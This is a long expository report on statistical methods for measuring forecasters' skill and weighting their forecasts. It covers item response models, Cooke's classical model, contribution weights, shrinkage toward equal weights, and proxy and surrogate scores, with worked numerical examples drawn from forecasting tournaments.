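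A forecaster could exploit this. Suppose she believes the status quo has a 0.8 chance of holding, and expects the question to have a weight of 2 if it holds and 0.5 if it doesn't. She would maximise her expected score by reporting 0.94. The model is much closer to proper than its predecessor, but an organiser shouldn't promise forecasters that honest reporting will always maximise their expected scores.

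Bo and colleagues then ran a test missing from the earlier study, using abilities estimated from the first three years of the tournament to predict the mean Brier scores of 130 people who also made forecasts in the fourth year. Their estimates explained 39% of the variation between people. Past Brier scores explained 37%, and the estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model explained 7%. All three together explained 42%.

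The ability estimate agreed well with its own later value but predicted later Brier scores poorly, and the better model barely improved on a simple average. However, the comparison favours measures built from Brier scores. People chose their own questions in all four years, so anyone who regularly picked easy ones would have had good Brier scores throughout. The comparison also used a group with few missing forecasts, where adjusting for question difficulty matters least.

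### How the models cope with gaps

To see how sparser tables affect the estimates, Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters with known abilities. With no missing answers, the estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. The correlation fell to 0.88 when 80% of the answers were deleted at random, and to 0.85 when less able forecasters were more likely to skip questions. For question difficulty, the correlation fell more, from 0.85 with no missing answers to 0.73 with random deletion and 0.61 when less able forecasters skipped more.

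These results are good given that four-fifths of the answers were missing, but each simulated person still answered about 31 questions on average. The simulation also generated its data from the model being tested, and the weaker forecasters skipped questions without regard to their content. It doesn't show how well the model would work if each person answered only three questions and chose the easiest ones.

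The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later US government tournament, provided a harder test with real people. Volunteers on one platform could choose from 188 questions and answered an average of about 14. After 80 questions had resolved, researchers tried to predict each person's accuracy on the rest from past performance and background information such as education and test scores. They explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between people when they measured past performance with an item response model, compared with 41% using a simpler regression that adjusted for difficulty and timing but had no discrimination parameter, and 34% using a standardised score.

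The item response model lost its advantage over the simpler regression when the researchers tested both on a final set of held-back questions. The two methods predicted people's accuracy about equally well, and both beat the standardised score. The results were similar in a second season with paid participants. The simpler regression took seconds to run, whereas the item response model could take an hour or more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting for difficulty and timing, and an organiser with a small panel loses little by giving every question the same discrimination.

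### Skill or strategy

The way ability is estimated can also change conclusions about what makes people better forecasters. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned participants to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability, and concluded that teams and training both helped. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalysed the project's first two years with item response models that added traits for strategic behaviour, including tendencies to choose certain questions and to forecast at certain times. With these traits in the model, the effects of teams and training on ability shrank or disappeared, and some reversed.

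Barbara Mellers, who led the original study, disagrees in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. She argues that accurate forecasters must be skilled at choosing questions and timing forecasts, and she proposes a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

This dispute is partly about what "ability" should mean, so statistics can't settle it. Experts' talent for choosing questions may benefit an organiser who lets them choose, as the trivia experiment described earlier suggested. But an organiser who assigns the questions gains nothing from that talent and should remove its effect from the ability estimate.

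A different approach to timing also casts doubt on the original result. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) propose strictly proper versions of the Brier score that give errors more weight as the deadline nears, because someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at first. Suppose one forecaster's daily score is 0.36 in the first half of a question's life and 0.04 in the second, and another's is the reverse. Both average 0.20. If the weights rise linearly from zero, the second half gets three quarters of the total weight, and their scores become 0.12 and 0.28. Using data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, Schuler and colleagues found that teams and training may not improve foresight by this measure.

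### Getting more from each question

A yes-or-no question provides little information about skill, because a good forecaster can easily be unlucky. Researchers have therefore begun to ask for quantile forecasts of numbers such as prices or inflation rates. The forecaster gives the value that she thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, then does the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

Zhu, Budescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people to forecast the same 36 quantities by giving quantiles and by assigning probabilities to preset ranges. The quantile format needed fewer questions to measure skill reliably, and accuracy on one set of quantile questions better predicted accuracy on another. But more people misunderstood the quantile format, and some gave lower values for higher quantiles.

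Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, fitted an item response model to quantile forecasts from 1,194 people. They first divide each error by the historical standard deviation of the quantity, so that errors in petrol prices and share indices are comparable. The model then treats errors as scattered around a typical error for each question and quantile, with a spread of

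σⱼ / e^(aⱼθᵢ)

The spread is smaller for people with higher ability. On a question with a σ of 1 and a discrimination of 0.5, it is 0.61 for someone with an ability of 1 and 1.65 for someone with an ability of −1.

The centre of the scatter is the panel's typical error, which need not be zero. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3% and the typical median forecast was 3.5%. Someone whose median was 3.5% looks better in this model than someone who said exactly 3%. Setti and colleagues regard the shared error as uncertainty that nobody could have removed, which is often fair on a single question. But the model penalises a specialist who is regularly right when the crowd is wrong, the person an organiser would most like to find. Setti and colleagues report that abilities estimated in some weeks were good predictors of accuracy in other weeks.

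When Setti and colleagues checked whether questions kept the same properties over a month, they had to fix every question's discrimination at 1 because stable estimates would have required a larger sample. A panel of 40 specialists is far too small to estimate discrimination for each question.

### A one-hour test

If the forecast table has too little data on an expert, the organiser can test her separately. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines forecasting questions with short tests of reasoning skills, such as using base rates and updating on new evidence. The latest version takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy. The top fifth of test takers were about as accurate as superforecasters.

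The test is still an imperfect filter, since an organiser who admitted only the top quarter of scorers would have turned away a third of the superforecasters. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, notes that an earlier version of the test was better at picking out the worst forecasters than the best. That version explained more than 60% of the variation, but its reasoning tests alone explained only about 40%. The difference matters because reasoning tests give a result at once, while the forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve.

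Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, try to shorten the reasoning part by choosing each person's next test according to her results so far. The idea comes from exams such as the GRE. In the two-parameter model, the information that a question provides about someone's ability is

a²p(1 − p)

where p is her chance of getting it right. With a discrimination of 1, this is 0.25 for a question she has a 50% chance of answering correctly and about 0.05 for one she has a 95% chance of answering correctly, so the harder question is worth five of the easier ones. The method needs questions whose properties are already known. Reasoning tests can be reused and so meet this condition, but a forecasting question expires once its outcome is known.

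### One ability or several

All these models give each person a single ability. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues call this assumption "surely incorrect" for their tests but keep it, because they want one number for predicting accuracy and because adding more abilities makes each estimate noisier. Superforecasters do well across many topics, which gives the assumption some support. But most of them are generalists answering questions outside anyone's particular expertise, so their success is little evidence of whether a machine learning researcher's skill carries over to questions about the labour market.

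Models with several abilities come in two kinds. In a compensatory model, strength in one can make up for weakness in another:

logit(p) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − δ

For example, θ₁ could be general judgment and θ₂ knowledge of the subject. In a non-compensatory model, a forecaster needs both. One version multiplies two probabilities, so someone with a 0.9 chance of knowing the relevant facts but a 0.2 chance of interpreting them properly has a 0.18 chance of being right.

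For a panel of specialists, the natural choice is to model a separate ability for each field and allow the abilities to be correlated. Each ability is then estimated from fewer answers. Suppose an expert has answered ten questions in each of two fields, all with a discrimination of 0.5. A single ability estimated from all 20 answers has a standard error of 0.41, while two abilities estimated separately have standard errors of 0.53 each. If the two abilities are known to have a correlation of 0.8 across the panel, answers in each field also help estimate ability in the other, and the standard errors fall to 0.48. The single ability has the smallest standard error, but it may be the wrong quantity to estimate if the expert's ability differs between fields.

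This borrowing works only if some people answer questions in both fields. Bo and colleagues give the example of financial analysts, some of whom cover only car makers and others only telecoms companies. They say an item response model can still compare the two groups, provided both industries require the same kind of expertise and the analysts come from the same population.

Without shared questions, the model fits equally well if all the abilities and difficulties in a field shift together, just as in the fixed-effects model, so comparisons between fields depend on the priors. Bo and colleagues' model uses a prior standard deviation of 1 for ability and 5 for difficulty. With 20 analysts and 20 questions in a field, these priors lead the model to attribute about 96% of an unexplained gap to the questions and 4% to the people, regardless of the true cause.

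A generalist such as Cleo links the two fields only if the model gives her a single ability for both. If it gives her a separate ability in each field, the model doesn't determine which of the two is higher.

Pooling rarely requires comparing abilities across fields. The pool for a question includes only the people who answered it, so if Ana and Cleo answered an AI question and Ben did not, the pool depends on how Ana compares with Cleo on AI, and Ben's ability is irrelevant. The organiser can estimate abilities separately within each field, as long as the experts in that field have answered enough of the same questions. She needs comparisons across fields to award a single prize, or to decide how much to trust a specialist's forecasts outside their own field.

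## Performance weights from a short track record

A performance weight is an expert's share of the pooled forecast, set by measured past accuracy so that better experts have more influence. If the organiser knew every expert's accuracy exactly, the best weights would do at least as well on average as equal weights. But with only a few scores per expert, she can easily lose more accuracy by misjudging the weights than she gains by using them.

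Suppose two people forecast inflation without bias, and their errors are unrelated, with variances of 1 and 1.44. If the better forecaster gets a weight of w, the variance of the pool's error is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 1.44

Equal weights give an error variance of 0.61. The best weight on the first person is 0.59, which lowers the variance to 0.59. So even knowing exactly how accurate each person is reduces the error variance by only 3%. If the second person's error variance were 9 instead, the best weight would be 0.9 and the variance would drop from 2.5 to 0.9. Unequal weights are worthwhile when experts differ a lot in accuracy, and the organiser has to judge from past scores whether they do.

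### How far to trust a score

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, start from an equation that psychologists use for test results:

measured score = true skill + error

Take an expert's score to be her average Brier score after difficulty adjustment, measured from the panel's average. Let true skill have a variance of τ² across the panel, and let luck on a single question have a variance of σ². Averaged over n independent questions, luck has a variance of σ²/n, so measured scores have a variance of τ² + σ²/n. The best estimate of an expert's true skill is her measured score multiplied by the share of this variance that comes from skill:

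trust = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

Shrinkage multiplies an expert's observed lead over the average by n/(n + k), where n is the number of questions answered and k is the variance of luck on one question divided by the variance of true skill among experts. For example, if the standard deviations are 0.2 for luck and 0.03 for skill, k is 0.04/0.0009, or about 44. Five answers then give a multiplier of about 10%, so an expert who beat the average by 0.10 on those questions is probably better by only about 0.01. The multiplier reaches 50% at 44 answers and 90% at 400.

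Picking the top scorer makes the problem worse. In a panel of ten with these values, the expert with the best average after five questions will typically look about 0.145 better than the panel, but her true advantage will average about 0.015.

An organiser can estimate k by splitting each expert's answers into two halves and correlating the two halves' scores across experts. If each half has n questions, the expected correlation is also n/(n + k), so the estimate of k is n(1 − r)/r, where r is the observed correlation. The next table applies this to three groups of forecasters. Its values of k are rough, because people within each group answered very different numbers of questions.

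| Forecasters | Source | Questions per half | Correlation | Implied k | Trust in five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, active individuals | Atanasov and Himmelstein | about 21 | 0.75 | 7 | 41% |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, volunteers | Himmelstein and colleagues | about 7 | 0.36 | 13 | 29% |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, paid participants | Himmelstein and colleagues | about 27 | 0.54 | 23 | 18% |

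All three values are well below 44, so short records can be more informative than the illustration suggests. But these were open crowds, in which skill probably varied more than it does among specialists already vetted by an organiser. Halving the standard deviation of true skill quadruples k. The scores also reflect stable habits such as updating. When Atanasov and Himmelstein scored only each person's first forecast on a question, which is all a one-time survey collects, the correlation was 0.68 and the implied k was about 10.

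### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long known formulas for the best weights, yet pools that use them often do worse than a simple average. This is called the forecast combination puzzle. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues attribute it to the formulas treating the weights as fixed numbers, when in practice people estimate them from limited data.

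Suppose the organiser's estimate of the best weight is right on average but varies by chance, independently of the current forecasts. The variance of the pool's error then rises by

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

In the inflation example, the second variance is 2.44. Equal weights differ from the best weight by 0.09, which adds 0.09² × 2.44, or 0.02, to the expected squared error. An estimated weight therefore does worse than equal weights if its typical error is greater than 0.09. If the forecasters' errors follow a bell curve, estimating the weight that precisely takes roughly 30 past outcomes for each forecaster. The improvement over equal weights is at most the 3% reduction calculated earlier.

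When the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the pool can also be biased even if each forecast is unbiased. This happens if a forecaster tends to get a high weight when her forecast is above the others.

Correlated errors make the weights even harder to estimate. If the two forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the better one should get a weight of 0.92. With a correlation of 0.9, she should get 1.29 and the other −0.29, so a small mistake about the correlation changes the weights a lot. A panel of 20 has 190 such correlations to estimate. Claeskens and colleagues discuss earlier work by the economists Smith and Wallis, who found that if weights must be estimated, it is better to ignore the correlations and use only each forecaster's average squared error. That keeps the weights between 0 and 1 and leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but in the European Central Bank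 test described earlier, weights of this kind did no better than equal ones.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, avoids the wait for a track record by testing experts at the start with seed questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) defines these as questions whose answers are already known, or will be known before the study ends, and which come from the same field as the questions of interest. In one study of food-borne illness, experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

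For each quantity, an expert typically gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score tests whether the true values fall into the intervals at those rates. If sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i and pᵢ is the stated probability, the gap over N seed questions is

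2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is a p-value, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

Suppose Ida and Tom each answer ten seed questions. Ida's intervals, from lowest to highest, contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values. Her gap is 1.5 and her calibration score is 0.68. Tom is overconfident, and his intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. His gap is 15 and his score is 0.002.

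An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It compares her distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over a background range, which extends slightly beyond the values that the panel gave. If interval i covers a share rᵢ of that range, the information score for a question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

The model averages this over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, Ida's percentiles of 20, 40 and 80 score 0.28. Tom's percentiles of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76, because he puts 90% of his probability in a tenth of the range.

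An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores if her calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. If these information scores are typical of Ida and Tom, their products are 0.19 and 0.003. Ida gets 98% of the weight even without a cut-off, and all of it with a cut-off of 0.05. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ by much less, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by being confident.

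The analyst can test different cut-offs instead of choosing one by judgment. She builds a pool with each, scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were an expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. One version of the model also varies an expert's weight from question to question, depending on how informative the expert's answer is.

The pool is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce false confidence. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged percentiles give a range from 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely.

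### Evidence from 49 studies

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the model on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, or about 12 questions per study. Experts differed widely, and about three quarters would fail a calibration test at the 5% level.

For each study, the researchers set weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the pool on the rest. With ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening in at least 42 studies would be about two in ten million. Across the studies, the product was typically 1.63 times as high with performance weights.

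The gain came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43, somewhat worse than the 0.54 for equal weights. The test also used the measure that the weights are designed to improve, so it is strong evidence that they improve that measure on new questions, but weaker evidence that they would improve a Brier score.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single-number forecasts, using averages of the experts' medians as the benchmark. The benchmark's errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those from the medians of performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from the medians of equally weighted distributions. The researchers call these improvements of 65% and 46%, but the errors fell by 39% and 32%. Most of the improvement came from averaging whole distributions instead of medians. Performance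 weights reduced the error by about a further 12%, which may overstate their benefit because the comparison appears to have used the same seed questions to set the weights and to measure the errors.

One objection is that a dozen seed questions are too few. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated weights from 560 different sets of 13 questions. Only eight experts received weight in any set, and seven of their weights ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. They also found that the method's advantage was greatest when the panel included an expert with a high calibration score.

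Another objection is that differences on the seed questions may not persist. An expert might do badly because she was tired or because the questions happened not to suit her. To test whether luck could explain the differences, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, when chance would produce only two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

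This shows that an expert's answers have something in common, such as a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, but it can't show that whatever they share will last. A bad day also affects all of an expert's answers, so shuffling breaks up its effect as thoroughly as it breaks up the effect of low skill.

Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that equal weights can be as good as performance weights only if the differences between experts are random, but that doesn't follow. In the illustration with a k of 44, the experts really do differ, yet after five answers, weighting them by their scores could produce a worse forecast than weighting them equally.

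The classical model is hard to apply to a sparse table of event probabilities for two more reasons. First, it requires every expert to answer the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues excluded from the shuffling test the few experts who hadn't answered them all. Second, Hanea and colleagues say the evidence for performance weights comes from forecasts of quantities. They say measuring experts reliably on event probabilities takes many more seed questions because the scores are less stable, and that studies of event probabilities often omit seed questions to avoid tiring the experts.

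General knowledge questions are a poor substitute for a forecasting track record. Himmelstein and colleagues gave forecasters a true-or-false quiz on current geopolitics and asked how confident they were in each answer. The correlation between overconfidence on the quiz and worse forecasting accuracy was only about 0.15.

### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure an expert by how much worse the pool would be without her. In terms of Brier scores, her contribution to a question is

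pool's score without her − pool's score with her

A positive number means she helped. The method averages each expert's numbers over the questions she answered, drops everyone whose average is zero or negative, and weights the others in proportion to their averages.

An expert's contribution is zero when her forecast matches the crowd's, whether the crowd is right or wrong, and high when she is right and most others are wrong. Under a plain average of past scores, she gets just as much credit for agreeing with an accurate crowd, even though her forecast then adds nothing to the pool.

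Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers chose which events to forecast. The data covered 1,233 people and 104 events, but about 90% of the possible forecasts were missing. To limit the role of luck, they calculated weights only for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events. They set the weights for each event using all the other events. The table below converts their results to Brier scores.

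| Pool | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| All 1,233 people, equal weights | 0.164 |
| 420 people with at least ten answers, equal weights | 0.163 |
| The same 420, weighted by past scores | 0.227 |
| 220 people with the best past scores, weighted by those scores | 0.199 |
| 220 people with positive contributions, equal weights | 0.135 |
| The same 220, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

Weighting by past scores made the pool much worse than a simple average, which is consistent with the combination puzzle. Contribution weights reduced the average Brier score by 28%, and about 60% of that improvement came from dropping people with negative contributions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a logarithmic score, the improvement was only 7%.

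They then forecast 90 new events using only earlier results, which is closer to what an organiser could do in practice. The mean Brier score fell 26%, from 0.164 with equal weights to 0.121 with contribution weights. (The paper gives 39%, which doesn't match those averages.) The weighted pool was better on 71 of the 90 events. But when they calculated weights separately for the 16 economic events, the score worsened from 0.163 to 0.214.

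Results from the Good Judgment Project also varied. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues included only forecasters who had answered at least 20 questions. Contribution weights reduced the error relative to equal weights by 48% to 64% across four groups of forecasters in one year and by 10% to 38% in the next. The gains were smallest for teams whose simple average was already very accurate. Weighting by past scores also usually beat equal weights in these data, so it doesn't always fail as badly as it did on the volunteer website.

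Budescu and Chen also applied their method to the European Central Bank's survey. It improved the inflation forecasts, but the growth forecasts remained worse than spreading probability evenly over all seven categories. Weighting can't make up for knowledge that the whole panel lacks. Of the economists, 41% had a positive contribution for one variable and a negative one for the other, so a record in one field may be a poor basis for setting weights in another.

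Each volunteer on the website had answered few questions, but each event had about 127 forecasts. When fewer people answer a question, each forecast has a larger effect on the pool's score. Suppose an expert gives 0.9 to an event that happens, and the others' forecasts average 0.5. In a group of 100, her forecast improves the pool's Brier score by 0.004. In a group of three, it improves the score by 0.116, or 29 times as much. Her average contribution will therefore depend mostly on the questions that the fewest people answered. Multiplying each contribution by the number of other respondents would reduce the ratio from 29 to about 0.6.

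Her contribution also depends on who the other respondents are. In the small table at the start of this report, Ana's average contribution is 0.10, Ben's is −0.01 and Cleo's is −0.03. As with peer scores, Cleo falls behind Ben because she also had to compete with Ana. The method would drop both Ben and Cleo, leaving nobody to forecast the labour questions. An organiser with three or four forecasts per question should at least keep everyone in the pool and adjust their weights, because these comparisons are too noisy to justify excluding people.

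### Traits and past accuracy

The organiser may know something about an expert before she has any scores. Himmelstein and colleagues measured how well such information predicted accuracy in the two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Volunteers in the first season spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Together with age, gender and education, the results explained 14% of the variation in forecasting accuracy between people. Education accounted for almost half of that, followed by intelligence and thinking style. A shorter set of tests in the second season, with paid participants, explained 11%, but education no longer helped.

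After only 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy on later questions better than these traits did in both seasons. In the volunteer season, the most useful part of the performance record was at first activity. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made, including updates, predicted their later accuracy better than their earlier accuracy did. Among the paid participants, whose activity levels were more alike, past accuracy was the most useful part of the record from the start.

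The predictions kept improving as more questions resolved. In the second season, traits and past performance together explained 35% of the differences between people after 80 questions had resolved and 53% after 200. These figures count resolved questions, not each person's answers. When 20 questions had resolved that season, the average participant had made only nine forecasts on them.

The researchers then ranked people by predicted skill and used the ranks as weights on new questions. They scored the pooled forecasts with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

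| Weights based on | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Traits only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Past accuracy only | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Traits and past accuracy | 0.236 | 0.325 |

The rows with past accuracy measure it using item response estimates, though simpler measures were nearly as good. In the first season, traits alone provided almost all of the improvement, even though past accuracy was much better at predicting how individuals would do. In the second season, the improvement was smaller, and most of it came from past accuracy. Roughly separating stronger from weaker forecasters is apparently enough for a pool, and estimating each person's skill more accurately adds little.

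### Shrinking the weights toward equality

When track records are short, an organiser can shrink each expert's score toward the panel's average before turning the scores into weights. Experts with no record then count as average, and an expert's weight moves away from an equal share only as evidence about her builds up. If trait data are available, the organiser can instead shrink each score toward the accuracy predicted from the expert's traits. For newcomers, Budescu and Chen similarly suggest mixing each person's measured contribution with a constant and relying less on the constant as the record grows.

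In the following example, five experts have difficulty-adjusted Brier scores based on different numbers of questions. The panel's average score is 0.20, k is 44, and each weight is inversely proportional to the score.

| | Answers | Measured score | Trust | Shrunken score | Weight from measured score | Weight from shrunken score | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 40 | 0.15 | 47% | 0.176 | 17% | 22% | 0.30 |
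| Marc | 20 | 0.18 | 31% | 0.194 | 14% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Nora | 10 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.200 | 12% | 19% | 0.35 |
| Omar | 5 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.185 | 50% | 21% | 0.90 |
| Pia | 5 | 0.35 | 10% | 0.215 | 7% | 18% | 0.50 |

Omar has the best measured score, but it comes from only five questions. Without shrinkage he gets half the weight, and his forecast of 0.90 pulls the pooled forecast up to 0.63. With shrinkage he gets 21%, slightly less than Lena, whose score is worse but comes from many more questions. The pooled forecast is then 0.49, the same as the simple average to two decimal places.

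The order of the steps matters. If the organiser first calculated weights from the measured scores and then shrank those weights toward 20%, Lena would get about 19%. That is less than an equal share, even though she has the longest record and the second-best score, because Omar's lucky start would already have reduced her weight.

The pooled forecast is not very sensitive to k. With a k of 7, the lowest value estimated earlier, Omar's weight rises to 26% and the pooled forecast to 0.51. Using 7 instead of 44 therefore changes the forecast by two percentage points, whereas taking the measured scores at face value would change it by 14.

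## Judging experts before the outcomes are known

A panel forecasting events decades away has no outcomes to score when the organiser needs to set weights, not even the five that Omar had. According to the newsletter post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes roughly 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to resolve that many. Seed questions can replace the missing outcomes only if someone can write enough good ones in the right field.

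Before the outcomes are known, the organiser can still use the forecast table to judge experts. Several methods score an expert by comparing her forecasts with other people's, and each depends on an assumption about how often the crowd is right.

### Proxy scores

A proxy score is a Brier score that uses a pool of forecasts in place of the unknown outcome. If the expert's forecast is p and the pool is c, her score is (p − c)², and lower is better. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues proposed proxy scores in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) for questions that all resolve on the same day, such as which party will win each US state, and for questions that resolve far in the future, such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030.

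The next table shows the score of each of the five experts from the previous example against the mean forecast of the other four. Omar's proxy score, for instance, is (0.90 − 0.3875)², or 0.263.

| | Forecast | Mean of the others | Proxy score | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Marc | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
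| Nora | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.031 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Omar | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.263 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Pia | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Omar has by far the worst proxy score, though he would have the best Brier score if the event happened. Pia's proxy score is nearly perfect because she forecast 0.5 and the panel was divided.

A little algebra shows when such scores can be trusted. If the event's true probability is q, then

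(p − c)² = (p − q)² + (c − q)² − 2(p − q)(c − q)

The organiser wants to measure (p − q)², the expert's error. The pool's error, (c − q)², is the same for everyone compared with the same pool, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The final product lowers the score of anyone who errs in the same direction as the pool. If the pool is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average, this product averages to zero and proxy scores rank people as Brier scores would. Witkowski and colleagues proved that the score is strictly proper only under this condition.

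An average of many forecasts tends to be too close to one half, so they moved the mean outward before using it, which turns 0.6 into 0.69. (The next section explains this adjustment, called extremizing.)

The test used 426 people's early forecasts for 98 Good Judgment Project questions. For each of 210 pairs of people with at least 60 questions in common, the outcomes of 30 questions were used to decide who was the better forecaster. The test then measured how often proxy scores and Brier scores on up to 30 other questions favored the same person. With 30 questions, proxy scores did so 65% of the time and Brier scores 71%.

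Thirty outcomes don't always identify the better forecaster, so the researchers corrected for that. If each set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability c, independently of the other, two sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². Agreement of 71% implies c = 0.82. By the same reasoning, proxy scores identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than scores based on real outcomes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and two people forecast 0.6 and 0.8. The event does not happen 20% of the time, and the worse forecaster then gets the better Brier score. A proxy score favours the better forecaster whenever the pooled forecast is above 0.7. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* similarly reports that, in a study of 894 people, scores based on other people's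 forecasts measured skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

An organiser can also compute proxy scores on the same questions whose forecasts are to be pooled. Witkowski and colleagues tested this on pairs of forecasters, where the winner was whoever scored better on 30 questions once the outcomes were known. Proxy scores on those same 30 questions picked out the winner 71% of the time, as often as outcome-based scores on 30 other questions did. But the two forecasters in each pair had answered many of the same questions, which is rare when specialists each answer only a few.

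### Surrogate scores

Surrogate scores compare each forecast with a reference that may be wrong, then correct for the reference's error rate. Yang Liu, Yiling Chen and colleagues developed them in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018). In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, a computer draws a stand-in outcome of 1 or 0 for each forecast, and the probability of a 1 is the mean forecast of everyone else who answered the question.

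The stand-in has two error rates. It is 1 with probability e₀ when the event doesn't happen, and 0 with probability e₁ when it does. Let B₁ be the expert's Brier score if the event happens and B₀ her score if it doesn't. When the stand-in is 1, her surrogate score is

[(1 − e₀) × B₁ − e₁ × B₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

When the stand-in is 0, the formula is the same with the subscripts 0 and 1 swapped.

Suppose she forecasts 0.7 and both error rates are 0.2. Her surrogate score is −0.043 if the stand-in is 1 and 0.623 if it is 0. If the event happens, the stand-in is right 80% of the time, so her surrogate score averages 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which equals her true Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, the average is 0.49, which also equals her true Brier score. Single surrogate scores are far from the true score, so the correction needs many questions to be useful.

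Nobody can observe the error rates, so the method estimates them from patterns across the whole table. In a simplified version, two independent sources that are each wrong 20% of the time agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement of 68% therefore fits an error rate of either 20% or 80%, and only the assumption that the crowd does better than chance rules out 80%.

The method also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed, and that forecasts relate to outcomes in the same way on every question. Both assumptions fit a specialist panel poorly, because its members read the same reports and may be much better at labour questions than at AI ones. In the extreme case, two experts who copy each other always agree, so their estimated error rate is zero however bad their forecasts are.

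*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores in practice to reward people for judging scientific claims when the questions would never resolve. The researchers concede that without outcomes they can't say much about whether they found the best experts.

### Using agreement to choose forecasters

Wang and colleagues tested whether such scores improve a pool. They used proxy scores, surrogate scores and three scores from peer prediction, a field that designs rewards for honest answers when nobody can check them. These three scores measure how closely a person's answers track those of a randomly chosen peer.

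Correlated agreement gives experts credit only for agreeing more often than chance would produce. If two experts each say yes to half the questions, chance would make both say yes 25% of the time. If both do so 40% of the time, the extra 15 percentage points count in their favour. Someone who says yes to everything gets no credit, because her answers match other experts' no more often than chance would produce. To apply this to probabilities, the researchers treated a forecast of 0.7 as a 70% chance of saying yes.

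They ranked people by each score and, for each question, averaged only the forecasts of the top-ranked people who had answered it. They kept ten people or a tenth of the panel, whichever was larger. Graded weights worked about as well as this cutoff.

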